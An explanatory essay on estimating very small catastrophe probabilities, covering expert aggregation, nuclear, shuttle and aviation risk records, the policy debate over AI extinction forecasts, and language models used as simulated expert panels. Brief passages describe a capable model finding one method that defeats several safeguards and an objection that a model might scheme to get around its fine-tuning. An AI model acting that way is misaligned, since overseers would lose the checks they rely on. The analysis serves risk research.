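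When errors follow a bell curve, the average of 100 guesses is about ten times as precise as one guess. If the errors have fat enough tails, averaging no longer improves precision. For example, the average of a million draws from a Cauchy distribution is as variable as a single draw. The average may seem to settle as the sample grows, until one gigantic value shifts it again. Cooke's simulations show this pattern, and data from several fields have similarly fat tails. Adding experts made the combined point forecast worse because each new expert could add a gigantic error. More diverse panels also did worse.

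Because probabilities can't exceed 1, the average of a panel's estimates settles as the panel grows, but real panels are too small for this to help with tiny risks. Suppose one expert in 1,000 would say 10 percent and the rest would say one in a million. The average over all experts is then about 1 in 10,000. A panel of 20 has a 98 percent chance of including none of the experts who would say 10 percent, and its average will then be one in a million. If it includes one of them, its average will be about 1 in 200. No panel of 20 will come near the average over all experts, which may itself be far from the true risk.

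The median would be one in a million in both cases. It is stable because the one dissenting expert's estimate doesn't change it, but that expert might be the only one to have noticed a problem. Cooke doubts that any way of combining point forecasts will work well when the errors vary this widely.

Cooke recommends asking each expert for a probability distribution instead, for example a low, middle and high value for the number of failures per year. When experts did this, larger and more diverse panels were better calibrated, and weighting experts by their measured performance helped further. The advice suits failure rates and other quantities but is harder to apply to a single yes-or-no event such as extinction by 2100, because one probability is already the expert's whole distribution.

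### Should governments use the numbers?

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the danger of engineered pandemics. It treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating that danger, while acknowledging that they may be wrong.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not use such estimates for AI at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

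- By induction from similar past events, as car insurers do. There are no past events similar enough to extinction from AI.
- By deduction from a trusted theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would cause a global famine. AI has no such theory.
- By pointing to a good track record. But skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI, and ordinary scores barely register errors about rare events.

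They support the last point with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another also knows it but never says less than 1 percent. The two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Being 95 percent sure that the better forecaster scores higher would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score. To see why, let ε be the 1 percent floor. Only a fraction ε of questions have true probabilities below it, and on those the second forecaster's average loss is around ε for the log score and ε² for the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, the difference is around ε² or ε³. Random noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶.

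They conclude that systematic overestimation of rare events is "simply empirically undetectable". That is too strong for forecasters who never go below 1 percent, because a tester who suspected this could ask only about very unlikely events. If a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 independent events and none happens, that is already evidence of overestimation by the rule of three. But to expose someone who says 1 in 10,000 when the truth is one in a million, the tester would need about 30,000 such events, so their conclusion is largely justified for extreme probabilities.

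Narayanan and Kapoor also point to the spread of answers in the tournament. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. If governments must trust one group, Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters, because earlier research found domain experts less accurate. The 2025 results weaken that argument, since the two groups were similarly accurate.

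In his blog post *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad responds to Richard Yetter-Chappell, another philosopher, who had argued that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. They disagree about the "time of perils", the hypothesis that the risk of extinction is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs extensive argument before anyone gives it a probability as high as 1 percent. Otherwise, people can make almost any speculation important by attaching a modest-looking number to it.

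Yetter-Chappell replied that the 1 percent illustrated how expected value works, and that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. He also thinks that refusing to give a number in practice gives the possibility no weight. The debate included a parody, the "time of carols", in which humanity spends the future tied up and listening to carols. He considers this far less credible than the time of perils, and few would disagree, but he gave no probability for it either.

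Karger's defence of numbers is more practical. People who hold hearings on AI risk, or vote on laws about it, already assume that the risk is large or small enough to justify what they are doing, though they rarely say so. Published forecasts give them specific numbers to dispute, and a record for seeing later how opinion has changed. This is a good reason to collect forecasts, but it doesn't show that any of them are accurate.

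The objections apply equally to very low estimates. Someone who says that the risk from AI is one in a million has no more past cases to draw on than someone who says 10 percent, and no better theory. Thorstad's demand for argument applies too, since one in a million amounts to being 99.9999 percent sure that the catastrophe won't happen. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. Their reason is that people use high estimates to justify restricting AI, and those who want restrictions should bear the burden of proof. That reason is political and doesn't bear on which estimates are accurate. A reader commented that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and that policies should also work well if the risk turns out to be high.

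Narayanan and Kapoor themselves find it hard to avoid numbers. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called a 15 percent chance of doom optimistic, they remarked that this was about a thousand times more than they would call optimistic, which puts their own threshold for optimism at around 1 in 7,000. Once somebody states such a figure, others can check it against the person's other beliefs, such as how likely the pessimists are to be right.

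## The record of tiny failure probabilities in nuclear power, spaceflight and aviation

Engineers who design reactors, spacecraft and airliners have some similar cases to count and some trusted theory to calculate from, while forecasters who judge the risk of extinction from AI have neither. Since the 1970s, these engineers have estimated many accident probabilities at below 1 in 10,000, and some of their machines have now run long enough to compare the estimates with what happened.

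### Building a small number from larger ones

In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers calculate a one-in-a-million probability from larger ones, and seldom ask anyone to estimate it directly. They use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a car that won't start, and works backwards to its possible causes.

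Suppose a chemical tank overflows only if an automatic cut-off, a backup valve and a human operator all fail to stop the flow, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the probability of an overflow is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Confirming that figure directly would take about three million trials without an overflow. But a thousand tests of each safeguard would produce about ten failures, which is enough for a rough estimate of 1 in 100. Three thousand tests can therefore do the work of three million.

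The saving depends entirely on independence. Suppose that 1 time in 1,000 a power cut stops the cut-off and the valve and leaves the operator without working instruments. Engineers call this a common cause. The probability becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001,

which is about 1,000 times worse. Better safeguards would hardly help. If each failed only 1 time in 1,000, the independent part would fall to one in a billion, but the total would still be about 1 in 1,000. The power cut has the same effect here as a flawed argument has in the formula of Ord and colleagues.

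Testing each safeguard separately is also unlikely to reveal the problem. The power cuts raise each one's failure rate only from 10 in 1,000 to about 11, and it would take tens of thousands of tests to notice the difference. Engineers usually have to think of the common cause themselves or discover it when it causes a failure.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first full risk assessment of nuclear power plants, the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the study, which took three years and cost about four million dollars. His team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. American reactors of this type had by then run for a total of only about 200 years, with no meltdowns. By the rule of three, that record alone could support only an upper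 bound on the meltdown rate of about 1 in 70 per year.

The worst accident the team considered would kill 3,300 people soon after it happened, and the team put its probability at about one in a billion per reactor per year. Only about 1 meltdown in 50,000 would be that bad, because it would require a large release of radioactivity, unfavourable weather and many people nearby. The team estimated that its probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

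The NRC later explained that the team estimated how often reactor pipes break mainly from data on oil and gas pipelines, because reactors had so little history of their own.

In 1977 the NRC asked seven specialists, including critics and defenders of the Reactor Safety Study, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the study's method but could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that the uncertainty was "greatly understated" and that the study's error margin of a factor of five was too small, but they had no better figure.

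Their most striking example concerns the control rods that shut a reactor down. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. The arithmetic implies that a single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the answer is 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. If one rod's failure means a 1 percent chance that all three fail, the answer is 10⁻⁶, a million times higher. The team treated these as a lower and an upper bound and took the geometric mean:

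√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

An ordinary average of the same two bounds would have been 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

They preferred an NRC staff estimate based on a real fault, a shutdown system at a German reactor that operators found broken during a test. One such fault in 659 reactor-years is about 1.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. With monthly tests, a broken system would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so it would be broken about 6 of every 100,000 times a reactor suddenly needed to shut down. That is four to five times the figure in Rasmussen's study. Although nobody was hurt, the German fault provided better evidence about common causes than averaging between bounds did.

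Lewis and colleagues did not object in principle to estimating probabilities from people's judgments. They pointed out that racetrack odds are only opinions, yet match the results remarkably well over the long run. Rasmussen's engineers had judged the probabilities of single steps in an accident, often of a kind they knew well, rather than simply guessing the probability of a meltdown. The reviewers expected very large errors only for events with which there was no experience at all, such as the bursting of the steel vessel around the core.

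One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, was more doubtful and questioned whether the method could show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than the operating record alone could prove. Some of the reviewers also admitted to a "nagging uncertainty" that the analysts might have missed an important type of accident.

The nuclear industry disputed part of the Lewis Committee's verdict. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high. But it also estimated that the error bars were 13 times too small, so the industry's consultants agreed with the committee that the study understated its uncertainty. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the NRC responded to the committee's review by announcing that it did not consider the overall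 risk figure reliable.

### Meltdowns since 1975

Six months after the review, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had named small leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC paid this finding too little attention. The study's ranking of dangers was therefore useful, even though its probabilities were in doubt.

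Four more power reactors have since suffered major meltdowns, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 years in total. At the rate in the 1975 study, we would expect about one meltdown in that time, and there have been five. If we count accidents instead of reactors, there have been three, and if the study's rate were correct, three or more would happen about 8 percent of the time.

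The comparison is rough because Rasmussen's team analysed only two American reactors in detail and claimed to cover only plants of that generation, while Chernobyl had a very different design. The rate of 1 in 20,000 was probably too low for the world's reactors, but perhaps by no more than the stated factor of five. A rate 12 times lower still is hard to reconcile with the record.

The three accidents involved five reactors because of a common cause at Fukushima, where a single tsunami flooded backup generators and electrical equipment at several reactors at once. An analyst who multiplied the generators' failure probabilities as if the failures were independent would have calculated a very low probability of losing them all.

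The one-in-a-billion figure remains untested. No reactor accident has quickly killed thousands of people, but 20,000 reactor-years without such an accident supports only an upper limit of about 1 in 7,000 per reactor per year. The true probability could be 100,000 times the estimate and still fit the record.

### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers. At the managers' rate, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

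People disagreed almost as much about the main engines alone:

| Source | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman made his own estimate by counting engine failures. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Engineers had fixed many of the causes, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each mission used an engine for about 500 seconds, which gives a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. That figure excludes known problems that engineers had not solved.

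Solid-fuel rockets had a longer record, and a safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fair for mature designs. He thought great care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unachievable. Each shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters, so its risk from them was double that of a single rocket. NASA officials rejected the comparison because the earlier rockets had carried no crew. They wrote that with people aboard, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

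The shuttles flew 135 missions before NASA retired them in 2011, and two were lost, about 1 in every 68 missions. The chance of losing two or more would have been below one in a million at the managers' rate, and about 39 percent at a rate of 1 in 100.

This comparison is biased in the engineers' favor, because Feynman spoke to them after the Challenger accident. The 110 later flights are a fairer test. NASA lost one of them, Columbia, in 2003. One loss in 110 flights is still about 330 times as likely under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 as under management's 1 in 100,000.

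The managers also had warnings. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and the managers called this a "safety factor of three". Feynman answered that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. If a new bridge cracks a third of the way through a beam under its normal load, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing. The erosion should have raised the managers' estimate of the risk, but they took it as reassurance.

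Even a careful estimate covers only the parts that somebody has examined. Feynman looked at the space shuttle's boosters, engines and computers, but he noted that nobody had made a similar study of the orbiter or the external fuel tank. Columbia later broke up because foam from the tank had damaged the orbiter's wing.

### Pipe breaks that nobody has seen

The NRC later used elicitation to estimate how often reactor pipes of different sizes would break. American regulations require a plant's emergency cooling to cope with a complete break of the largest pipe, however unlikely that is, and the agency was considering whether to relax this rule. It published the results in 2008 as *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829).

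Twelve experts were first trained to express uncertainty as numbers. Several then worked out break rates for a few well-defined cases, using operating records and models of how cracks grow. Each expert judged how much more or less likely other breaks were than these, so they did not have to produce tiny probabilities from nothing. They gave a middle value, a range they considered 90 percent likely to contain the truth, and their reasons. Interviewers questioned each expert for a day, and the experts could revise their answers afterwards.

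The table shows the combined estimates for pressurized-water reactors, the most common type.

| Size of hole (at least) | Middle estimate per year | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| ½ inch | 1 in 260 | 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 43 |
| 7 inches | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 71 million to 1 in 160,000 |
| 31 inches | 1 in 830 million | 1 in 29 billion to 1 in 12 million |

The top of the range is about 33 times the bottom for the smallest breaks and about 2,300 times the bottom for the largest. The experts agreed fairly well about what makes pipes fail, such as corrosion at welds, but much less about the numbers. The bounds reflecting their disagreement spanned up to a factor of 1,000.

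Only the smallest breaks had happened often enough for their rate to be measured. The experts' average estimate was about twice the observed rate for pressurized-water reactors and less than 20 percent above it for boiling-water reactors. This is good agreement, but it isn't an independent test, because many of the experts had started from the operating record. It is also little evidence that their estimate for the 31-inch break is accurate, since they judged that break to be millions of times rarer.

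How the analysts combined the experts' answers mattered more than any other choice they tested. They mainly used the geometric mean, which stayed close to the middle expert's answer. The ordinary average gave significantly higher results. For example, if three experts say one in a million, one in 100 million and one in 10 billion, the geometric mean is one in 100 million. The ordinary average is about one in 3 million, roughly 34 times higher, because nearly all of it comes from the one-in-a-million answer.

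Someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average of their estimates, while someone who wants to know what a typical expert believes should use the geometric mean. The NRC did not recommend one set of numbers for every purpose, and sensibly told users to consider what they needed the estimate for. But this means a regulator with a fixed limit could pass or fail the same plant on the same expert opinions, depending on which average it used.

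### Two shutdown systems at Sizewell B

*Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) explains how the weaker limit that British regulators accepted for the Sizewell B shutdown software fitted into the plant's total.

The reactor had two protection systems, one run by software and one built from fixed electrical circuits. Together they were supposed to fail at most once in ten million demands. The original plan was

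10⁻⁴ (software) × 10⁻³ (circuits) = 10⁻⁷.

The regulators were not confident enough in the first figure. They licensed the plant after concluding that the circuits were ten times better than they had thought, which changed the sum to

10⁻³ (software) × 10⁻⁴ (circuits) = 10⁻⁷.

The total stayed the same, and it still depended on the two systems failing independently. Using different technologies makes a shared fault less likely, but if one event in 100,000 disabled both, the total would be about 100 times higher.

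By 2007 nobody had reported a software failure in operation. But a reactor rarely needs an emergency shutdown, so this record can't show whether the software meets even the weaker limit. The case mainly shows that regulators can respond to weak evidence by claiming less reliability for a system, provided that something else in the plant supplies the rest of the protection needed.

Littlewood also shows that a single test record can support several claims. After 4,602 demands without a failure, a tester can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99 percent confidence, below 1 in 2,000 with 90 percent confidence, or below about 1 in 6,700 with 50 percent confidence.

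### One failure in a billion hours

Tiny failure probabilities seem to have been used most successfully in airliners. Each critical system is allowed at most 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, or one in a billion hours. This figure comes from taking the limit for the whole aircraft, one such failure in ten million hours, and dividing it among about 100 critical systems.

Littlewood considers this less silly than it sounds, because aircraft were achieving the figure of one in ten million. If 100 systems together cause one catastrophe in ten million hours, they average one in a billion hours each. A fleet that flies 30 million hours without a catastrophe from any of them has accumulated three billion system-hours, so by the rule of three its service record can support 10⁻⁹ per hour as an average over many systems.

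The operating record can't show that one particular system meets the target of less than one failure in a billion hours. If a fleet flies ten million hours a year, it takes three years without a failure to show that a given system fails less than once in ten million hours, and 300 years to show that it meets the target. Littlewood cites an estimate for aircraft software of about one failure in ten million hours per system, which is a hundred times the target rate. All these figures rely on past operation. A new aircraft has no such record before it enters service, and the limits on software testing leave a large gap in the evidence.

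Certification standards require stricter development procedures for more critical software. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says that claims that following such procedures can establish a failure rate below one in a billion hours "have no scientific basis". Good procedures can improve software, but organizations with excellent procedures still sometimes produce seriously flawed programs.

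The record also depends on what people count as a failure. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy winds and skidded on the wet runway. Its software blocked reverse thrust for nine seconds because the landing gear was not compressed on both sides, which the designers had taken to mean that the aircraft was still in the air. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway. The software had followed its specification, so an investigator looking for programming errors would have found none.

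If nobody can verify the target in advance, the low accident rate needs another explanation. The most convincing is that manufacturers change their designs slowly and fix the problems that appear over millions of flight hours. Littlewood's review of accident statistics fits this explanation. Aircraft types with large fleets had very good records, and for some types a disproportionate share of the losses came early. The A320 had several accidents in its first years and a low accident rate later. Pilots and airlines were learning too, so the early accidents don't show that the aircraft's systems were at fault.

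Feynman's comparison of aircraft and shuttle engines supports the same conclusion. Makers of aircraft engines usually test the materials first, then single parts such as bearings, then the complete engine. NASA designed the shuttle's main engine all at once, at the limits of existing engineering, and engineers then struggled to trace the causes of its faults. The two industries also treated warning signs differently. The American aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA had started to count only blades that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had failed.

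The Boeing 737 MAX shows that an aircraft's good safety record may not carry over to a modified version. The 737 had flown for half a century when Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of the new aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, and killed 346 people. The National Research Council had warned in general terms that a modified system is a new system, because changing one part can affect parts left unchanged.

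The calculation is still useful. Engineers who have to justify a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ must look for any single fault that could bring down the aircraft and add a backup for each one they find. The target has probably prevented accidents this way, even though nobody could show beforehand that a particular system met it.

### What AI developers can borrow

Reactor engineers could count how often pumps and valves failed, and judge the remaining steps in an accident from experience with similar equipment. AI developers can do this for some of the safeguards around a model, such as access controls, filters and human reviewers, but not for the model itself, because a neural network has no separate parts like pumps to test.

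A developer can still draw a fault tree with the model and its safeguards as separate boxes, but failures with a common cause are a serious problem. If a filter is a copy of the model it checks, both may miss the same danger. Unlike a broken pump, a capable model might also search for and find one method that defeats several safeguards.

AI is best placed on warning events, because companies can observe far more minor failures than reactor operators ever could. But they can't explain how minor failures grow into major ones. Many of the NRC's pipe experts regarded cracks and leaks as a good guide to the danger of a break, and they had physical models of how a crack spreads. Nobody has a comparable model of how a chatbot's false statements could lead to a loss of control, so a developer who sees fewer false statements doesn't know how much to lower its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

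AI developers also change their designs much faster than reactor operators do. The pipe experts assumed that reactors would keep running much as they had before, and some of those plants have operated for over 40 years. AI companies replace their models every few months, often with ones that have new abilities and tools. A clean record for last year's model is evidence about this year's model only to the extent that the two behave alike, and how alike they are is a matter of judgment.

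Reactor designers also protect against wrong probabilities by making the emergency cooling able to handle a complete break of the largest pipe, so an expert who is wrong by a factor of 1,000 about the chance of that break has not necessarily endangered anyone. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that all five industries they surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, combined probabilities with fixed guarantees of this kind. They argue that AI needs such guarantees too, but that developers can't yet give strong ones for systems whose workings they don't understand. Until they can, an error in a tiny probability matters more for AI than for a reactor pipe.

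## Language models asked to estimate risks

The twelve experts who estimated how often reactor pipes break each spent a day in interviews, whereas a language model gives a probability, with reasons, for about a cent. Researchers have therefore begun to use models in place of human experts, both to answer single questions about catastrophe and to act as whole panels.

### One question for 241 models

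Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The question's wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kauk queried each model five times at each of its reasoning settings, each time requesting a probability, a 90 percent range, the most likely cause and a short explanation. The answers cost about $35 in total.

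| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90 percent of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models agree far more closely than the researchers do. A little of the difference comes from the method, since Kauk averaged five answers from each model while each researcher answered once. Based on the variation Kauk reports between runs, single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'. The question has no deadline, so the 10 percent figure isn't comparable with the forecasting tournament's estimates for 2100.

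More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model at the cheap end of the market gave 7.0 percent, and one at the expensive end gave 13.2 percent. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models, but not higher. Longer reasoning barely changed the best guess but raised the top of the 90 percent range by a few points. Loss of control over AI was given as the most likely cause in 88 percent of answers.

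### Why their agreement is weak evidence

Language models learn from much the same books, articles and websites, including published surveys of experts. Their agreement on a figure of about 10 percent is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had studied the risk separately, using different evidence. Kauk found that 18 percent of the explanations mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources, and concluded that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

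Statisticians have a formula for how much a shared source of error reduces the value of extra opinions. Suppose n estimates are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Their average is then only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to about ten independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, it comes to two, and adding another thousand models would hardly help.

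Nobody knows how correlated the models' errors are on a question about extinction. The narrow spread of their answers doesn't reveal this, because a shared error moves every answer in the same direction and leaves the spread unchanged. If the models mostly repeat what people have written, they would answer about 10 percent whether the true risk was 50 percent or one in a million, so by Bayes' rule their answers would be no evidence about which is true.

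Kauk considers the more favourable possibility that the more capable models give higher estimates partly because they have some information about what AI systems can do. They may have such information, since models can predict to some extent which questions they will answer correctly. Kauk's results are compatible with this explanation but don't show it. One test would be to train a model on data that excludes published estimates of the risk and see whether it still answers 10 percent. Even then, its training data would contain many of the same arguments as other models' data.

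An easier test would be to change the format of the question. The public's estimates of extinction risk fell enormously when FRI asked for "1 in X" and added examples of rare events. Kauk used a single English prompt and asked for a number between 0 and 1, so we don't know whether the models' 10 percent would also fall after a similar change.

### Fifty simulated experts

Other researchers ask a model to play several experts and combine the answers, hoping for some of the benefits of a human panel. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) built such a panel to estimate how likely various objections to a safety case were to hold up. The panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, each given one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst.

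The procedure followed the Delphi method and stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to experts whose answers had changed least between rounds, which rewards stability rather than accuracy.

Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the human crowd's. They were also better calibrated on these questions, even though the humans could use news that appeared after the model's training. But good calibration doesn't show that the panel could tell likely events from unlikely ones.

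GPT-4o-mini may not be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested 12 models on 334 other Metaculus questions and gave them relevant news articles. GPT-4o-mini got a Brier score of 0.274, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. OpenAI's larger o3 model scored 0.135. Lu did not test a panel, and 50 copies may do better than one, but copies of the same model probably share many of its errors.

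Newer systems forecast much better. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, one system has matched superforecasters on one benchmark, although the leading models still rank below experts in a separate evaluation.

The panel's stopping rule is unsuitable for tiny probabilities, and a better model would not fix it. Suppose half of the simulated experts say 1 in 100 and the other half say one in a million. Their answers differ by a factor of 10,000, but the standard deviation is only half a percentage point, so the panel would stop after one round and report a consensus of about 0.5 percent.

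### Predicting test scores

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports a more thorough evaluation, in which a panel of five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, estimated the success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. Lorenz and Fritz chose these rates because they could check them but the panel could not simply remember them. For each prediction, they hid one agent's score and showed the panel the scores of the other agents.

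With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the experts, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. The models don't seem to have done this by remembering the scores, since their errors were about three to four times as large when Lorenz and Fritz asked them to recall the scores for one set of tasks without any context.

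The panels also responded to evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the tasks, the correlation fell to −0.22 for one set and −0.40 for another. We would expect a negative correlation from someone who guesses near the average of the remaining scores, because leaving out a high score lowers that average. Restoring the names and descriptions raised the correlations to 0.97 and 0.92. Most of the improvement came from knowing which AI model each agent used.

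The simulated experts were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges of plausible values they gave contained the true value only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the set of tasks. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. Human experts' ranges have often been too narrow as well.

The benchmark test used a single round of answers, so it supports averaging five simulated experts but doesn't show that feedback between rounds helps.

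### Comparing simulated and human panels

Most quantities in a risk assessment have no measured value, so researchers compare the estimates of experts simulated by language models with those of human experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) did this for a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how increasingly capable AI systems would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five simulated experts, who estimated the same quantities.

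The simulated panel's probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average and never more than 15 percent away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, its estimates were up to 70 percent lower than the humans'. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, perhaps because five roles played by one model are less diverse than nine people.

Some of the simulated estimates were inconsistent. Each question described the hardest task that a hypothetical AI could solve and stated that it could also solve all the easier ones. An AI that solves a harder task should therefore help attackers at least as much, but the simulated experts sometimes gave it a lower estimate. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have judged the difficulty of some tasks better than they did when they ranked them. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which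 may have made it easier for them to give estimates that rose steadily with difficulty.

The simulated experts' narrow ranges affected the results even where their best guesses were reasonable. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues used a distribution with the mean

(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose that without AI an attack costs at least $1 million, most likely $2 million and at most $15 million. The mean is $4 million. If a simulated expert thinks that AI makes no difference but gives a range of $1 million to $3 million, the mean falls to $2 million, and AI appears to have halved the damage. Something like this happened in the study. In two of its nine attack scenarios, current AI seemed to reduce the total risk, partly because the simulated experts had replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical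 ones.

Agreement between a model's panel and human experts would not prove that either was right. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated an earlier study in which two human panels had estimated how much AI would help someone create malware. The human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of them by only 5 points, so how closely it matched human experts depends on which human panel it is compared with.

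They then repeated the ransomware study with two different models. The table shows the median estimates for the most capable AI.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

The explanations from both simulated panels included the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but their estimates were very different. An assessor could not have predicted from the explanations alone which panel would give the higher estimate.

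One question in the ransomware study shows how feedback can make a panel's estimates worse. The experts' worksheet stated that 30 percent of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The organizers wanted an estimate of the ransom when a victim pays, but the question was ambiguous. The human experts understood it as intended, while four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from 30 percent of $550,000, or $165,000. In the Opus panel, the only expert who understood the question as intended answered $575,000, learned from the summary that this was unusually high and cut the estimate to $275,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the problem by reading the models' reasoning. When they made the question clearer, all the starting estimates were within 6 percent of $550,000.

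The choice of model also mattered more than the choice of roles. In the first round, estimates from the same model in different roles differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from different models in the same role differed by 4.8. After one round of feedback, the difference between roles had shrunk to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Assigning five job roles to one model therefore adds little independent judgment, and feedback removes most of what it adds.

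### Getting the same answer again

Barrett and colleagues ran their panel ten times on each of eight objections to the safety case, and the results typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. For the objection that a model might scheme and so get around its fine-tuning, the average estimate was 19 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. They regard this reproducibility as an advantage over human experts, but it doesn't show that 19 percent is close to the truth.

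Kauk measured reproducibility by calculating how much of the variation in the answers came from lasting differences between models and settings, rather than from chance differences between runs. For a single answer, the share was 54 percent. For the average of n answers, it is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), with r = 0.54,

which gives 85 percent for five answers. More runs would bring it close to 100 percent. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from run to run. If a model says 1 in 10,000 every time and the true probability is one in a million, a thousand runs would give a perfectly reproducible answer that is 100 times too high.

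Developers can also make answers more alike without improving them. Models have a "temperature" setting that controls how random their output is. Barrett and colleagues found that setting it to zero made the simulated experts' answers too similar to be useful.

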